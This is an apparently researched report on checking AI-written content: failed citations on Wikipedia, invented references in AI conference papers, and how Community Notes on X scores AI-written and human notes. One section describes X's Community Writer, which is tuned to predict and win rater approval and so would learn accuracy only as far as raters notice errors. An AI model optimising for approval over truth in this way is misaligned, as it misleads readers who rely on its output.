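The better evidence against AI text is that nearly every cited sentence failed verification in most of the flagged articles, compared with 26.5% of claims in the biographies of notable people. But Wiki Education gives no sentence counts, and the 26.5% may include claims supported by a book that the article also cites but that the model couldn't read. The biographies have probably also had many more editors than a student's new article, and some of their text may itself come from AI.

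A proper test would take much less than a month of staff time. Someone could mix flagged articles with unflagged ones from the same courses, hide which were which, and count the unsupported sentences in both. In a July update, Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) describes a Pangram flag as correlated with failing verification, which is what such a test would establish. The flagged articles would very probably turn out worse, but it isn't clear by how much.

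### The work of refuting one citation

An AI-assisted translation shows why verification takes so long. The Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a non-profit, pays people to translate Wikipedia articles using language models. One of its drafts, about the French La Bourdonnaye family, cited a specific page of a book when discussing the family's origin. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that Ilyas Lebleu, a Wikipedia editor, checked the page and found that it didn't mention the family.

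To approve such a passage, an editor only has to read it and notice that it comes with a book and a page number, which takes a few seconds. To refute it properly, an editor has to:

1. work out which edition the citation means, since page numbers differ between editions
2. get hold of the book
3. read the cited page, possibly in another language
4. read the pages around it and look the family up in the index, in case only the page number is wrong
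5. compare the draft with the original article, to see whether the error came from the translation
6. correct or remove the claim, and explain why to anyone who objects.

Checking the citation against the book might take ten minutes with a searchable scan, but it could take days with a printed copy. Even then, the editor learns only that the citation is wrong, since the draft may well be right about where the family came from. An invented book would have been easier to check, because a catalogue search usually shows whether a title exists.

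Lebleu found such errors by checking the first few translations on a list, so they probably weren't isolated. Some articles had swapped sources or gained sentences with no source, and one on the 1879 French Senate election had gained paragraphs whose cited sources were about something else. An OKA job advertisement listed pay of $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week and an expected output of 5 to 20 articles a week, or two to eight hours per article. OKA's founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, told 404 Media that there was no fixed quota and that translators had to check their text against the cited sources. It is much less believable that translators did this checking if they had two hours per article rather than eight.

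### Making authors do the checking

Wikipedia's editors have responded by moving some of this work back to the people who add the text. Under their rules for OKA, a translator who receives four justified warnings within six months for text that fails verification will be blocked if editors find another example. By default, text on Wikipedia stays up until someone shows what is wrong with it, but editors may then delete the blocked translator's other work without checking it, unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for it.

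Zimmermann would have preferred the same standards for everyone. OKA now also has a second AI model compare each translation with the original. This should catch a source that the first model swapped, but not a citation that was already wrong in the original article.

When Pangram flags text in a live article, Wiki Education staff remove it and ask the author to quote, for each claim, the source paragraph that supports it. The author may put the text back after doing this. Finding the paragraphs is fairly easy for someone who has read the sources, but an author who pasted in a chatbot's answer has to do the research first.

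This seems to have worked. According to the July update, the share of student work that Pangram flagged peaked in spring 2025 and has since dropped to just above 10%. Most flags concern drafts and exercises. Wiki Education had expected about 25% of participants to add AI text to live articles in autumn 2025, but Pangram caught only 5%. However, the 25% came from extending an earlier trend, and the organisation has no good way to measure how much AI text Pangram misses. Some warned students may have learned to disguise AI text rather than stop using it.

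The English Wikipedia now bans most AI-written text. Lebleu proposed the new guideline, which passed with overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). The old guideline applied only to new articles that AI had written from scratch. The new one, which 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* dates to 20 March 2026, also forbids using AI to write or rewrite parts of existing articles. Editors may still let a model suggest small corrections to their own writing, as long as it adds no content. They may also use AI to translate articles, which is how the OKA errors came in.

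Stack Overflow's moderators ban AI answers because judging authorship is quicker than judging correctness. Wikipedia's editors have a similar ban but rely less on guessing who wrote what. Some people write like chatbots, and heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* reports that editors shouldn't reject a text for its style alone. They should check whether the text complies with the core content policies, which include verifiability, and look at the author's recent edits. This is fairer to the author, but somebody still has to open the sources.

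### Invented references at machine-learning conferences

Conference reviewers seem better placed than Wikipedia's volunteers to catch bad citations, because they are specialists and several of them read each paper before publication. In 2025, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, also instructed its reviewers to flag references that AI had made up.

In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers. They work for GPTZero, a Canadian company that sells software for detecting AI text and checking references. They listed 100 invented references in 51 papers (53 according to the heading of their table), or about 1% of the papers scanned. At least three reviewers had read each paper.

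In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) sorted the 100 references by type. Sixty-six were entirely invented, 27 mixed true and false details, such as a real title with the wrong authors, and 4 had a working link or identifier that led to a different paper. Ansari argues that such references get past reviewers because they contain something reassuring, such as a familiar name or a working link.

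That may explain some of them, but the list also includes references to "John Smith and Jane Doe" and to an author called "Firstname Lastname". No expert who read those would have been fooled, so most likely nobody read them. A survey in *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) supports this. It received 94 usable responses from researchers, and 76.7% of the reviewers among them did not thoroughly check references.

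Esau, Shmatko and colleagues at GPTZero had earlier scanned 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, another leading machine-learning conference, while they were still under review. *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions* reports that 50 of the papers had at least one invented reference. Three to five reviewers had already read each of the 50, and most had missed the problem.

The 300 papers were probably not typical, and the rate of one in six almost certainly doesn't hold for the whole conference. At that rate, more than 3,000 of the 19,525 valid submissions would have invented references, but Esau and colleagues expected to find only hundreds. ICLR's organisers later rejected 779 papers for rule violations of all kinds, including invented references. The true number could be higher than the rejections suggest, because authors withdrew another 5,042 papers, some of which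 may also have had invented references.

Two other groups have checked the references in accepted papers at several conferences, with different results. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) found that about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS 2025 had at least two references that were probably invented, around five times GPTZero's figure. GPTZero published only references that a person had confirmed, and it had found more than the 100 it listed, so the gap could reflect false alarms in *Phantom References*, omissions from GPTZero's count, or both. Xu and colleagues checked 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security and found untraceable references in 604 of them. The share of papers with such references rose from an average of 0.89% in 2020–2024 to 1.61% in 2025.

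The trend is similar in natural language processing research. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of these papers were at EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the conferences.

We can't calculate reviewers' false approval rate from these counts, because they cover only accepted papers and leave out any that were rejected after a reviewer spotted an invented reference. Someone would have to check every submission for invented references, then read the reviews to see who noticed them.

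### False alarms

Software that searches for references also flags many genuine ones. GPTZero's tool flags anything that it can't find online, which includes archival documents and unpublished work, so a member of staff checked every flagged reference before the company published its NeurIPS list. Other researchers report how few of their suspicious references turned out to be bad:

| | Suspicious references | Confirmed as invented or untraceable |
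|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 2,530 | 739 (29%) |
| *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), on computing education papers | 464 | 30 (6%) |

In *GhostCite*, 16 people took about a month to separate real problems from false alarms. That is roughly an hour per reference if they worked on nothing else, and they checked only whether the cited work could be traced.

Skipping this step can ruin a study. In January 2026 İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. In November he replaced the paper with İlter (2026), *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, which puts the share of invented references at 0.14%, or 13 out of 9,012. His original software had garbled many references when reading them from PDF files. None of the 939 citations it had classified as "phantoms" was invented.

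The software had also missed the citations that were actually invented. Nine of the 13 were in papers from which it had extracted no citations. Two of the 13 had a real paper's correct identifier but a false title and false authors, so a program that only tests whether the identifier works would have passed them. İlter found that automatically comparing author names caught few of the invented citations, and that finding them depended on reading the entries.

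In BetaKit's *Startup investigation reveals 50 peer-reviewed papers contained AI-hallucinated citations*, Blair Attard-Frost, a political scientist at the University of Alberta, warned of false accusations. GPTZero advertises 99% accuracy, and Attard-Frost pointed out that a 1% error rate across 20,000 submissions would mean 200 wrongly flagged papers. The number of initial false alarms could be higher, because according to Shmatko and colleagues, the 99% is the share of flawed citations the tool catches, and it wrongly flags genuine citations more often than it misses flawed ones.

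Human checks protect authors from wrongful rejection. The ICLR organisers found that their automated system often flagged genuine references, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. At least three people therefore reviewed each paper with flagged references. The organisers rejected papers confirmed to contain invented references, and authors could appeal.

### What expert reviewers add

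An invented reference doesn't necessarily mean that a paper's results are wrong. *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the NeurIPS board made this point and suggested that some authors had only asked a language model to format a reference from a partial description. This probably happened in at least one case. After GPTZero published its list, one team explained that something had gone wrong when they generated the reference, and supplied the real paper they had meant to cite.

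The board's defence works best for references that play little part in the argument. The problem is more serious if a paper justifies its method with an earlier result that doesn't exist. Even a harmless invented reference shows that the authors didn't check their reference list, which is a reason to look harder at the rest of the paper. ICLR's organisers rejected papers on this ground without having to decide whether the results were wrong.

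At least 38 of the 50 ICLR submissions on GPTZero's list had average ratings below 5 out of 10 from reviewers, although two averaged 8. We can't tell whether the bad references influenced the scores, but reviewers can reject a weak paper for its methods or experiments without looking at its references. Expertise helps most in judging methods and experiments, because the evidence is largely in the paper itself.

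Expert review has also let through a paper written entirely by AI. In early 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 system to a workshop at ICLR, with the organisers' agreement. Reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-written, but not which. One paper, which reported a negative result about a way of training neural networks, received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance. Sakana withdrew it before publication, as planned.

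This was a fairly easy test. Workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conference does, people at Sakana had chosen which three papers to submit, and the company judged that none of them was good enough for the main conference. Sakana also acknowledged citation errors, including one in which the system credited the LSTM, a well-known type of neural network, to a 2016 work by Goodfellow instead of the 1997 paper by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber that introduced it. Many machine-learning researchers could have caught that error from memory. Later in 2025, another company, Intology, announced that a paper by its AI system Zochi had passed a harder test, acceptance at the main conference of ACL, a leading venue for language research.

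Unlike the LSTM error, most citation errors can be found only by opening the cited paper, however much a reviewer knows about machine learning. Having several reviewers should help, because only one needs to check. If 23.3% of reviewers check references thoroughly, as the *GhostCite* survey suggests, and they are spread at random across papers, about 65% of papers with four reviewers would get at least one thorough check. But reviewers at the same conference share deadlines and habits, so they probably tend to skip the same work.

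Russinovich and colleagues used software to check the references at one conference for about four cents per paper. Their tool tests whether a cited work exists and has the right authors, but not whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Human authors also make unsupported claims. *OARelatedWork* (2024) reports that 10 of 121 statements in human-written summaries of research had no basis in the source material. In Wiki Education's flagged articles, real sources that didn't support the text were about ten times as common as invented ones. If AI-assisted papers are similar to those articles, the conferences have been counting the less common kind of error.

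## Community Notes: how notes are scored and how AI-written notes fare

Community Notes should help against fluent errors because a note normally links to a source and needs support from raters who usually disagree with each other. X publishes the ratings, so we know a lot about how these raters treat AI-written text. X has let AI systems propose notes since September 2025, and by June 2026 its own AI was writing more than half of the notes that readers saw. Raters like AI notes about as much as human ones or slightly more, but the scoring measures only their approval.

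### How the algorithm scores a note

Contributors rate a note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which the algorithm codes as 1, 0.5 and 0. It stores the ratings in a table with a row for each rater and a column for each note. *Be verified* points out that most cells are empty because each person rates only a small fraction of the notes. In *Needs More Ratings*, Laprevotte (2026) describes a table of about 1.5 million raters by 3 million notes.

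The core of the algorithm predicts each rating with this formula:

$$\text{predicted rating} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

- $\mu$ is the overall mean, which reflects how generous ratings are in general.
- $i_u$ is the rater intercept, which is higher for people who rate most notes generously.
- $i_n$ is the note intercept, which is higher for notes that do well with raters of every viewpoint.
- $f_u f_n$ is the rater's factor times the note's factor. It is positive when the two lean the same way and negative when they lean in opposite directions.

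The algorithm infers the factors from who tends to agree with whom, without any predefined viewpoints. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that on X these factors closely follow the political left and right. The algorithm chooses all these numbers together so that its predictions come as close as possible to the actual ratings, with a penalty for large values.

If right-leaning raters like a note and left-leaning raters dislike it, a right-leaning note factor can account for the ratings, so the note intercept can stay low. If both groups like the note, the factor can't account for the ratings, because any value that raises the predicted rating for one group lowers it for the other. The intercept has to rise instead, which is why the algorithm uses it as the note's helpfulness score.

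A note becomes visible to everyone when its status is "Currently Rated Helpful", which requires an intercept of at least 0.40, a factor between -0.5 and 0.5, and some further conditions. Notes that score badly become "Currently Rated Not Helpful", and the rest stay at "Needs More Ratings". The algorithm recalculates hourly, and a note's status can change for two weeks. X has added other scoring models to this core model, including one in late 2025 that can publish notes with fewer ratings, so these thresholds don't determine every note's status.

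### Two notes with 80% approval

Take a simple case in which the overall mean is 0.3 and all raters are equally generous, so every rater intercept is zero. Right-leaning raters have a factor of +1 and left-leaning raters a factor of −1. Two notes each get 80% "helpful" ratings:

| | Partisan note | Broadly liked note |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning raters who chose "helpful" | 80 of 80 | 16 of 20 |
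| Left-leaning raters who chose "helpful" | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Note intercept, before any penalty | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Note factor, before any penalty | 0.50 | 0 |

Everyone else chose "not helpful". For the partisan note, the average rating is 1 on the right and 0 on the left, so the best fit satisfies $0.3 + i_n + f_n = 1$ and $0.3 + i_n - f_n = 0$. Adding the equations gives $i_n = 0.2$ and subtracting them gives $f_n = 0.5$, so the note fails both conditions.

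If another 100 right-leaning raters call it helpful, its approval rises to 90%, but the camp averages are still 1 and 0, so the intercept stays at 0.2. The broadly liked note averages 0.8 in both camps, which gives it an intercept of 0.5 and a factor of zero.

The penalty on large values then pulls each intercept towards zero, which statisticians call shrinkage. Laprevotte calculates that it works as if every note started with about nine extra ratings that showed no helpfulness at all. For a note with $k$ ratings, it multiplies the intercept by roughly

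$$\frac{k}{k+8.97}$$

The broadly liked note has 40 ratings, so its intercept falls from 0.50 to 0.41 and it just passes. With 10 ratings in the same proportions, it would score 0.26 and fail. At this level of approval, a note needs 36 ratings to pass, while one that every rater finds helpful needs 12.

Shrinkage stops a handful of friendly accounts from getting a note published, but it also holds back many notes that raters like. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 unpublished notes that met every core condition except the intercept threshold. About 34% of them would reach that threshold if they kept getting ratings like those they already had. But among the older notes in this group, 44% received no further ratings from established raters after their first day.

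### What raters' agreement can't establish

The formula doesn't measure whether a note is true. If the broadly liked note contained a fluent error that fooled 80% of each camp, it would get the same score and appear under the post. A rater who opens the source and finds that it doesn't support the note has only one vote, like a sceptic on Reddit. If a note has 100 ratings from each camp, switching one from "helpful" to "not helpful" lowers the intercept by about 0.005.

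The opposite failure is also common on partisan subjects. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes claims that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press, the governor and law enforcement officials disputed the claims, and fact-checkers quickly wrote up the story. Both people and AI systems proposed notes, but none got enough agreement to appear.

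### How AI systems earn the right to write notes

X announced its AI Note Writer interface on 1 July 2025 with the slogan "AI helping humans. Humans still in charge" (The Week, *A new era for fact checking on social media*, 2025). Developers can use any AI model and connect an account to the interface as an AI note writer, which can propose notes but not rate them. Raters see purple text on the rating form when AI wrote a note, and the algorithm scores the note like any other.

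Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, who work on the programme at X, describe the rules in detail. AI writers can't write about any post they like. They choose from lists of posts that users have questioned, for example by requesting a note or asking X's chatbot Grok whether the post is true. Before a writer's notes go to raters, its 50 most recent test notes must pass three automated checks:

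1. At least 95% of the notes have working links.
2. A classifier finds no harassment or abuse in at least 98% of them.
3. Enough of them do well on a model called ClaimOpinion, which predicts from a note's text whether raters will find that it addresses the post's claim without giving an opinion. At least 30% must score above the bottom fifth of notes that raters approved in the past, and no more than 30% may score below the bottom twentieth.

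None of these tests checks whether the linked page supports the note. A real source that doesn't contain the claim would pass, and such citations were the main fault in the Wikipedia articles that Wiki Education flagged. By June 2026, 65 accounts had started the tests and 32 had submitted a note to raters. Only five had failed on ClaimOpinion. The others either never wrote 50 test notes or passed but published nothing.

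After that, a writer's daily quota depends on its "hit rate", which is its notes rated helpful minus those rated not helpful, divided by all its notes. New writers may submit 10 notes a day. A hit rate of 10% allows 50, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. If raters reject eight of the writer's last ten notes that got a verdict, the quota drops to two.

This gives developers a strong reason to learn what raters approve of. According to X's documentation page *Community Notes*, they can also have ClaimOpinion evaluate a draft before they submit it. They can therefore discard a draft that raters probably won't like before any person has read it.

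### AI and human notes on the same posts

Li and Bakker ran their own AI note writer from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok searched the web and X for evidence about a post, then OpenAI's GPT-5-mini decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. The system skipped about 36% of the posts it retrieved, mostly because people were unlikely to see them as misleading. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

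The AI notes did better in every political group. On the average note, these shares of raters chose "helpful":

| Raters | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Centrist | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

About half of the posts had only an AI note, which could distort these averages, so Li and Bakker also used a statistical model that accounts for differences between individual notes and raters. With this model, they estimated an AI advantage of about 10 points among centrist raters and nearly as much on the left, but only about 1 point on the right.

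AI notes' advantage looks smaller still when the same person rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post. In 71% of these comparisons, the person gave both notes the same rating. In the rest, the person rated the AI note higher 54% of the time.

Although the AI notes were rated better, X published a smaller share of them, with 13.07% reaching helpful status compared with 18.02% of the human notes. Timing explains much of the gap. AI writers have to wait until enough users have questioned a post, so when a post had both kinds of note, the human note came first 66% of the time. The AI notes received a median of 22 ratings and the human notes 51, and shrinkage penalises notes with few ratings.

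Li and Bakker tried several ways to make the comparison fairer. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, X published 27.9% of the AI notes and 27.0% of the human ones. Among notes written within an hour of each other on the same post, the figures were 21.6% and 22.8%. Neither difference is statistically significant. Overall, 1.1% of the AI notes ended up as "not helpful", against 4.1% of the human ones. The AI writer seems to have been about as good as people at getting notes published and better at avoiding rejection.

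Raters can also tick reasons for their ratings. Those who at least partly approved of a note were more likely to say it had good sources if it was written by AI than if it was written by a human (58.2% against 51.2%). Those with objections were less likely to call AI notes argumentative or biased (15.4% against 22.3%), but more likely to say that the post didn't need a note (36.6% against 25.7%). They called AI notes incorrect about as often as human notes (24.0% against 22.6%, a difference that could easily be chance). So the AI notes seem to have benefited from their sources and neutral tone, not from raters finding fewer mistakes.

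The praise for the AI's sources has some basis. The AI cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, compared with 1.6% for people, who cited posts on X far more often. Li and Bakker matched the links to a database that grades publishers for factual reporting. The AI's sources averaged 3.48 out of 5 and people's averaged 3.21, although the database covered only 58% of the AI's links and 38% of people's. A publisher's reputation doesn't show that the cited article supports the note, and the study did not check the notes against the facts.

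The AI notes were also longer and harder to read, at roughly a tenth-grade level compared with a seventh-grade level, so if polish helped them, it wasn't by making them easier to read. Raters also knew from the label that AI had written the notes, and we can't tell whether that raised or lowered the notes' ratings.

### An AI writer built to win approval

X's own system, the Community Writer, is much larger. Miller and colleagues froze its design from 2 to 29 June 2026 to measure it. It wrote 41% of all proposed notes in those four weeks and 52% of those rated helpful, while using only 22% of the ratings. It does so by predicting what raters will approve of at nearly every step:

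1. One model picks out posts that are likely to end up with a helpful note.
2. Two versions of Grok research each post and write up to three drafts each. X trained one of them on what raters had found helpful in the past.
3. ClaimOpinion selects the best draft from each version.
4. Other models reject drafts that raters probably won't approve, drafts that repeat recent mistakes, and drafts whose sources don't match the pictures or video in the post.
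5. After submission, another model looks at the incoming ratings every minute and deletes notes that are likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

The system does some real checking. Both versions of Grok can search the web, and if a note says a picture is old, the system compares screenshots of the cited page with the post to see whether both show the same picture. But X trained and tuned the system to get notes rated helpful. As with RLHF, it would learn to write accurate notes only to the extent that raters notice inaccurate ones.

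The system also discards most of what it writes. Miller and colleagues' figures for the different lists of posts add up to about 240,000 drafts in June. The system submitted about 40,000 of them, and raters approved about 3,600 of those, or 9%. Early deletion helps explain why it used so few ratings, since a note deleted after three ratings collects no more.

Of the posts with a helpful note, 42% had no human proposal. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that contributors saw the AI note, found it good enough and didn't write their own. Some probably did, but others may never have thought of writing a note on that post, in which case the lack of a human proposal is no evidence of how the AI note compares with a human one. The number of notes rated helpful and published on X each day, from people and AI together, rose 86% between September 2025 and September 2026.

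### Why the published figures differ

Published estimates of AI's share of visible notes range from 5% to 55%, mostly because the share grew quickly. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) gives an early figure for eight accounts. By mid-November 2025, an AI account was the programme's most prolific contributor, with 1,143 notes since 1 September, according to Mantzarlis's *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (2025). R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers the first seven months. Later figures come from Indicator, the newsletter Mantzarlis co-writes, and from DiResta's *Briefing* (2026), which Indicator published.

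| Source | Period | Accounts counted | Share of notes proposed | Share of notes rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CJR | September to early November 2025 | Eight AI accounts | not given | 5% to 10% a day |
| R Street Institute | September 2025 to March 2026 | 24 AI accounts | 7.4% | 13.9% |
| Indicator | First three weeks of May 2026 | Eight AI accounts | not given | 50.3% |
| Miller and colleagues | 2 to 29 June 2026 | Community Writer only | 41% | 52% |
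| DiResta | September 2026 | X's six accounts | not given | 55% |

R Street's average includes the first months, when AI accounts wrote as few as 93 notes in a month. By March they were writing 12.7% of all notes. R Street thought AI might write 10% to 20% of all notes by mid-2026, but in June X's AI writer alone wrote 41%.

The success rates are harder to reconcile. R Street found that 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes reached helpful status, while Li and Bakker found human notes ahead. The main difference is probably which posts the notes were on. R Street counted every note on X, including human notes on posts that few people saw. AI writers are limited to posts that users have questioned, and such posts presumably attract more raters. On posts of this kind alone, Li and Bakker found a human success rate of 18%, about twice R Street's figure. Much of the AI lead in R Street's data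 may therefore come from the choice of posts.

X's 9% figure is lower than R Street's 18% partly because it includes notes that the Community Writer deleted. The system also handles many posts that at most one user has formally asked about, which less successful AI writers cannot do.

R Street prefers another measure, the share of helpful notes among those that got a final verdict, which is 88.8% for AI and 68.5% for people. It estimates that about 6,200 of 7,040 AI notes with too few ratings would be rated helpful if they got enough. That estimate is probably too high. Contributors choose which notes to rate, and some will skip notes they think are weak, so the neglected notes may well be worse than the ones with verdicts.

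Like Li and Bakker, R Street found that the AI writers' main weakness was writing notes that raters thought unnecessary. "Note not needed" was the most common complaint, ticked in 50.6% of the "not helpful" ratings of AI notes and 42.4% of those of human notes. Li and Bakker's percentages are lower partly because they also counted people who found a note somewhat helpful. In one of R Street's examples, an AI correctly explained where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke. An accurate note can therefore score badly, which is another reason not to treat the score as a measure of truth.

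### Who runs the dominant accounts

DiResta's October 2026 briefing reports that most of the AI notes came from X itself. Six accounts running the Community Writer wrote more than 90% of all AI notes in September and 55% of all notes rated helpful. This became clear only when X's engineers published their paper and code and the programme's engineering lead discussed the system on X. In May, Indicator had described the eight leading AI writers as anonymous bots and written that power over the programme was passing to a small group of hobbyists and researchers.

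Even before AI arrived, a small share of authors wrote many of the helpful notes on Community Notes. The top 1% wrote almost a third of them in 2024, according to Indicator's *Community fact checking on X survived Elon Musk*. Those authors were many separate people with different habits, whereas the six AI accounts share software and an operator. A flaw in how their system researches one kind of claim could therefore appear in many notes at once.

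Miller and colleagues stress that the Community Writer uses the same public interface as everyone else and faces the same tests and quotas. DiResta doesn't dispute this but points out that X still has advantages. Outside developers have to pay to use Grok or to search posts on X, which are among the most cited sources in notes. X's engineers can do both for free and can afford to generate tens of thousands of drafts. When X's accounts and another AI writer both proposed a note on a post, X's note came first 90% of the time.

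DiResta also finds that X's accounts have a success rate of about 9%, which is similar to that of other leading AI writers and lower than that of some of the most prolific human writers.

X started the programme so that users rather than the company would decide what counted as misleading. Human raters can still block any note, but they can approve only proposed notes, and X now supplies most of the notes they approve.

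### Letting raters revise the text

In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, which let contributors help fix mistakes in a note instead of only rating it. When an experienced note writer flags a post, Grok drafts a note, and contributors rate it and suggest changes. Grok may then write a new version, so one person's research can change what everyone else reads, as on r/RealOrAI.

*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers all 19,146 note versions written by 5 May, on 10,600 posts. About 40% of suggestions challenged a claim and 7% criticised the sources. Nearly half included neither a link nor a checkable claim. Grok seemed fairly good at choosing which suggestions to adopt, judging by another AI model's comparisons of the versions. It adopted 38% of the criticisms of sources, but only 4% of objections to using AI and 1%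 of suggestions that expressed personal values.

Scores generally rose over successive versions. When Grok adopted a challenge to a claim, the note's intercept rose by about 0.085 more than after other revisions, a useful gain given the threshold of 0.40. Suggestions with links or other checkable evidence did not produce detectably larger gains. Since the analysis covers only 285 revisions, it could have missed a modest effect.

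Some of the overall improvement may not be real. The system is more likely to replace notes that score badly, and when a low score was due to chance, the next version will tend to score higher even if its text is no better. The raters also change between versions, as only 41% of those who rated a first version also rated the second.

Despite the revisions, only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes over the same period. De and colleagues attribute this to a lack of ratings. Collaborative notes had a median of 5 raters, even counting everyone who rated any version, and a note effectively needs at least 10 ratings to pass. Each new version also starts again with no ratings. Some of the posts with collaborative notes may be hard to write about or get little attention, since 76.5% of them had no other note.

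### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte's proposal, from November 2026, is to publish a note once its ratings are at least as good as those of notes that X has already published. The rule divides raters into two camps and measures four things in each: the strength of support, the strength of opposition, the number of raters, and the number of raters with strongly partisan records. It publishes a note that meets four conditions:

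1. The note does at least as well as five earlier published notes on all eight measures.
2. No earlier rejected note does at least as well as this one on all eight.
3. It has total support worth about eight typical ratings.
4. It would still pass the first three conditions if one more rater strongly objected.

The precedents don't have to be about the same subject, because the rule compares only ratings. In X's current formula, a mildly positive rating can lower a note's score, because it adds more to the number of ratings than to the support. The new rule fixes this by ensuring that a rating more favourable than the rater's usual one can never count against a note.

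Laprevotte tested the rule on 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026. It would have published 75% of the notes that X published and another 35,945 that X didn't. Raters later judged only 31 of these extra notes not helpful. When X and the new rule both published a note, the rule was typically about an hour faster.

People who choose to rate a note often have strong views about its subject, so Laprevotte judged the additions using ratings from people to whom X had shown notes at random. They found 85.8% of the additions helpful, compared with 90.8% of everything X published. If X rechecked the additions after two weeks and removed those that no longer passed, 22,351 would remain, with 91.0% approval. These ratings still measure only whether people liked the notes, so the test can't show whether the rule would publish more false ones.

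The rule would probably do little for notes that hardly anyone rates. The notes it added had a median of 50 ratings, close to the 57 for notes X published itself. Using the rule alongside X's current system would also make it easier to force a note to publication. In Laprevotte's simulations, five established accounts working together got 17.7% of the notes they targeted published, up from 4.0% under the current system. Blocking notes would become harder, with one account able to stop 5.6% of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4%.

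## Community Notes: whether notes rated helpful are accurate

Community Notes can fail by publishing a false note or by leaving a false post without a note. Published notes seem to be mostly true, although nobody has checked this for AI-written ones. Missing notes are a much bigger problem. In recent counts of vaccine posts and election posts, about 93% of each had no published note. The two failures are connected because a rule strict enough to keep out most false notes also keeps out many true ones.

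### An audit of vaccine notes

The best evidence on accuracy is a 2024 audit in the medical journal *JAMA* by a team led by John Ayers at the University of California San Diego. The team collected 45,783 notes from December 2022 to December 2023 and found 657 about COVID-19 vaccination, according to the Qualcomm Institute's *Study Finds X’s (Formerly Twitter’s) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers*. The reviewers, who included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, judged a random sample of 205, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*.

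The reviewers found 97.5% of the notes entirely accurate and 2% partially accurate, with the latter dealing with questions scientists still debate. One note, the remaining 0.5%, was false. Before settling their differences, the reviewers agreed on accuracy 96% of the time. Given sampling error, the true share of false notes could be as high as about 3%, which would still be a good record.

However, these were fairly easy corrections. One of the researchers said the notes "typically addressed obvious misinformation", and 37% were about conspiracy theories. The sample also ended 21 months before X let AI systems propose notes.

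The audit also doesn't measure the false approval rate, because it covered only published notes. If only 3 in 100 proposed notes had been false, X could have published notes at random and still been right 97% of the time.

### Whether the sources support the notes

Ayers's team rated 49% of the notes' sources as highly credible, 44% as moderately credible and 7% as low in credibility. But a credible source may not contain the claim that cites it, as Wiki Education found on Wikipedia. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Crowd*, looked for this problem in English-language health notes written between May 2022 and August 2025. (They are not the group that studied LinkedIn.) They took 634 notes that raters had found helpful and 634 that raters had found not helpful, all with working links, and put them through three checks:

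1. For relevance, the AI model GPT-4.1 decided whether at least one source added useful facts about the post's claim.
2. For correctness, GPT-4.1 decided whether the note distorted any of its sources.
3. For helpfulness, a smaller model called HealthJudge decided whether the note would help readers.

A note that failed one check didn't go on to the next.

| Share of notes that passed | Rated helpful | Rated not helpful |
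|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 89.3% | 71.5% |
| Relevance and correctness | 75.2% | 44.3% |
| All three | 73.2% | 5.5% |

Of the notes that raters found helpful, 68 failed on relevance. One of these responded to a post claiming that the American Heart Association had warned of irreversible heart damage in 90% of vaccinated people. The note linked to one of the association's general pages about heart disease, which didn't mention COVID-19 vaccines. A correction of that post could easily be true, but the link didn't support it.

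Another 89 notes had a relevant source but failed on correctness. Two human experts sorted these into three kinds of failure:

- **Lack of support.** The cited sources don't back up the claim.
- **Misinterpretation.** The note distorts details from the source or presents them selectively.
- **Overgeneralisation.** The note draws a broader conclusion than the evidence allows. An invented example would be a note that cites a study of healthy adults to say that a drug is safe for everyone.

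Raters gave these faults some weight, since the notes they approved passed the first two checks much more often than the ones they rejected. In the full collection, raters had found 2,971 health notes helpful and 742 not helpful. If the two samples are typical of those groups, raters approved about 87% of the notes that passed both checks and 64% of the badly sourced notes, meaning those that failed on relevance or correctness. The 64% figure is close to a false approval rate. These estimates exclude the 87.9% of health notes that never got a verdict.

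### Whether fluency misled the raters

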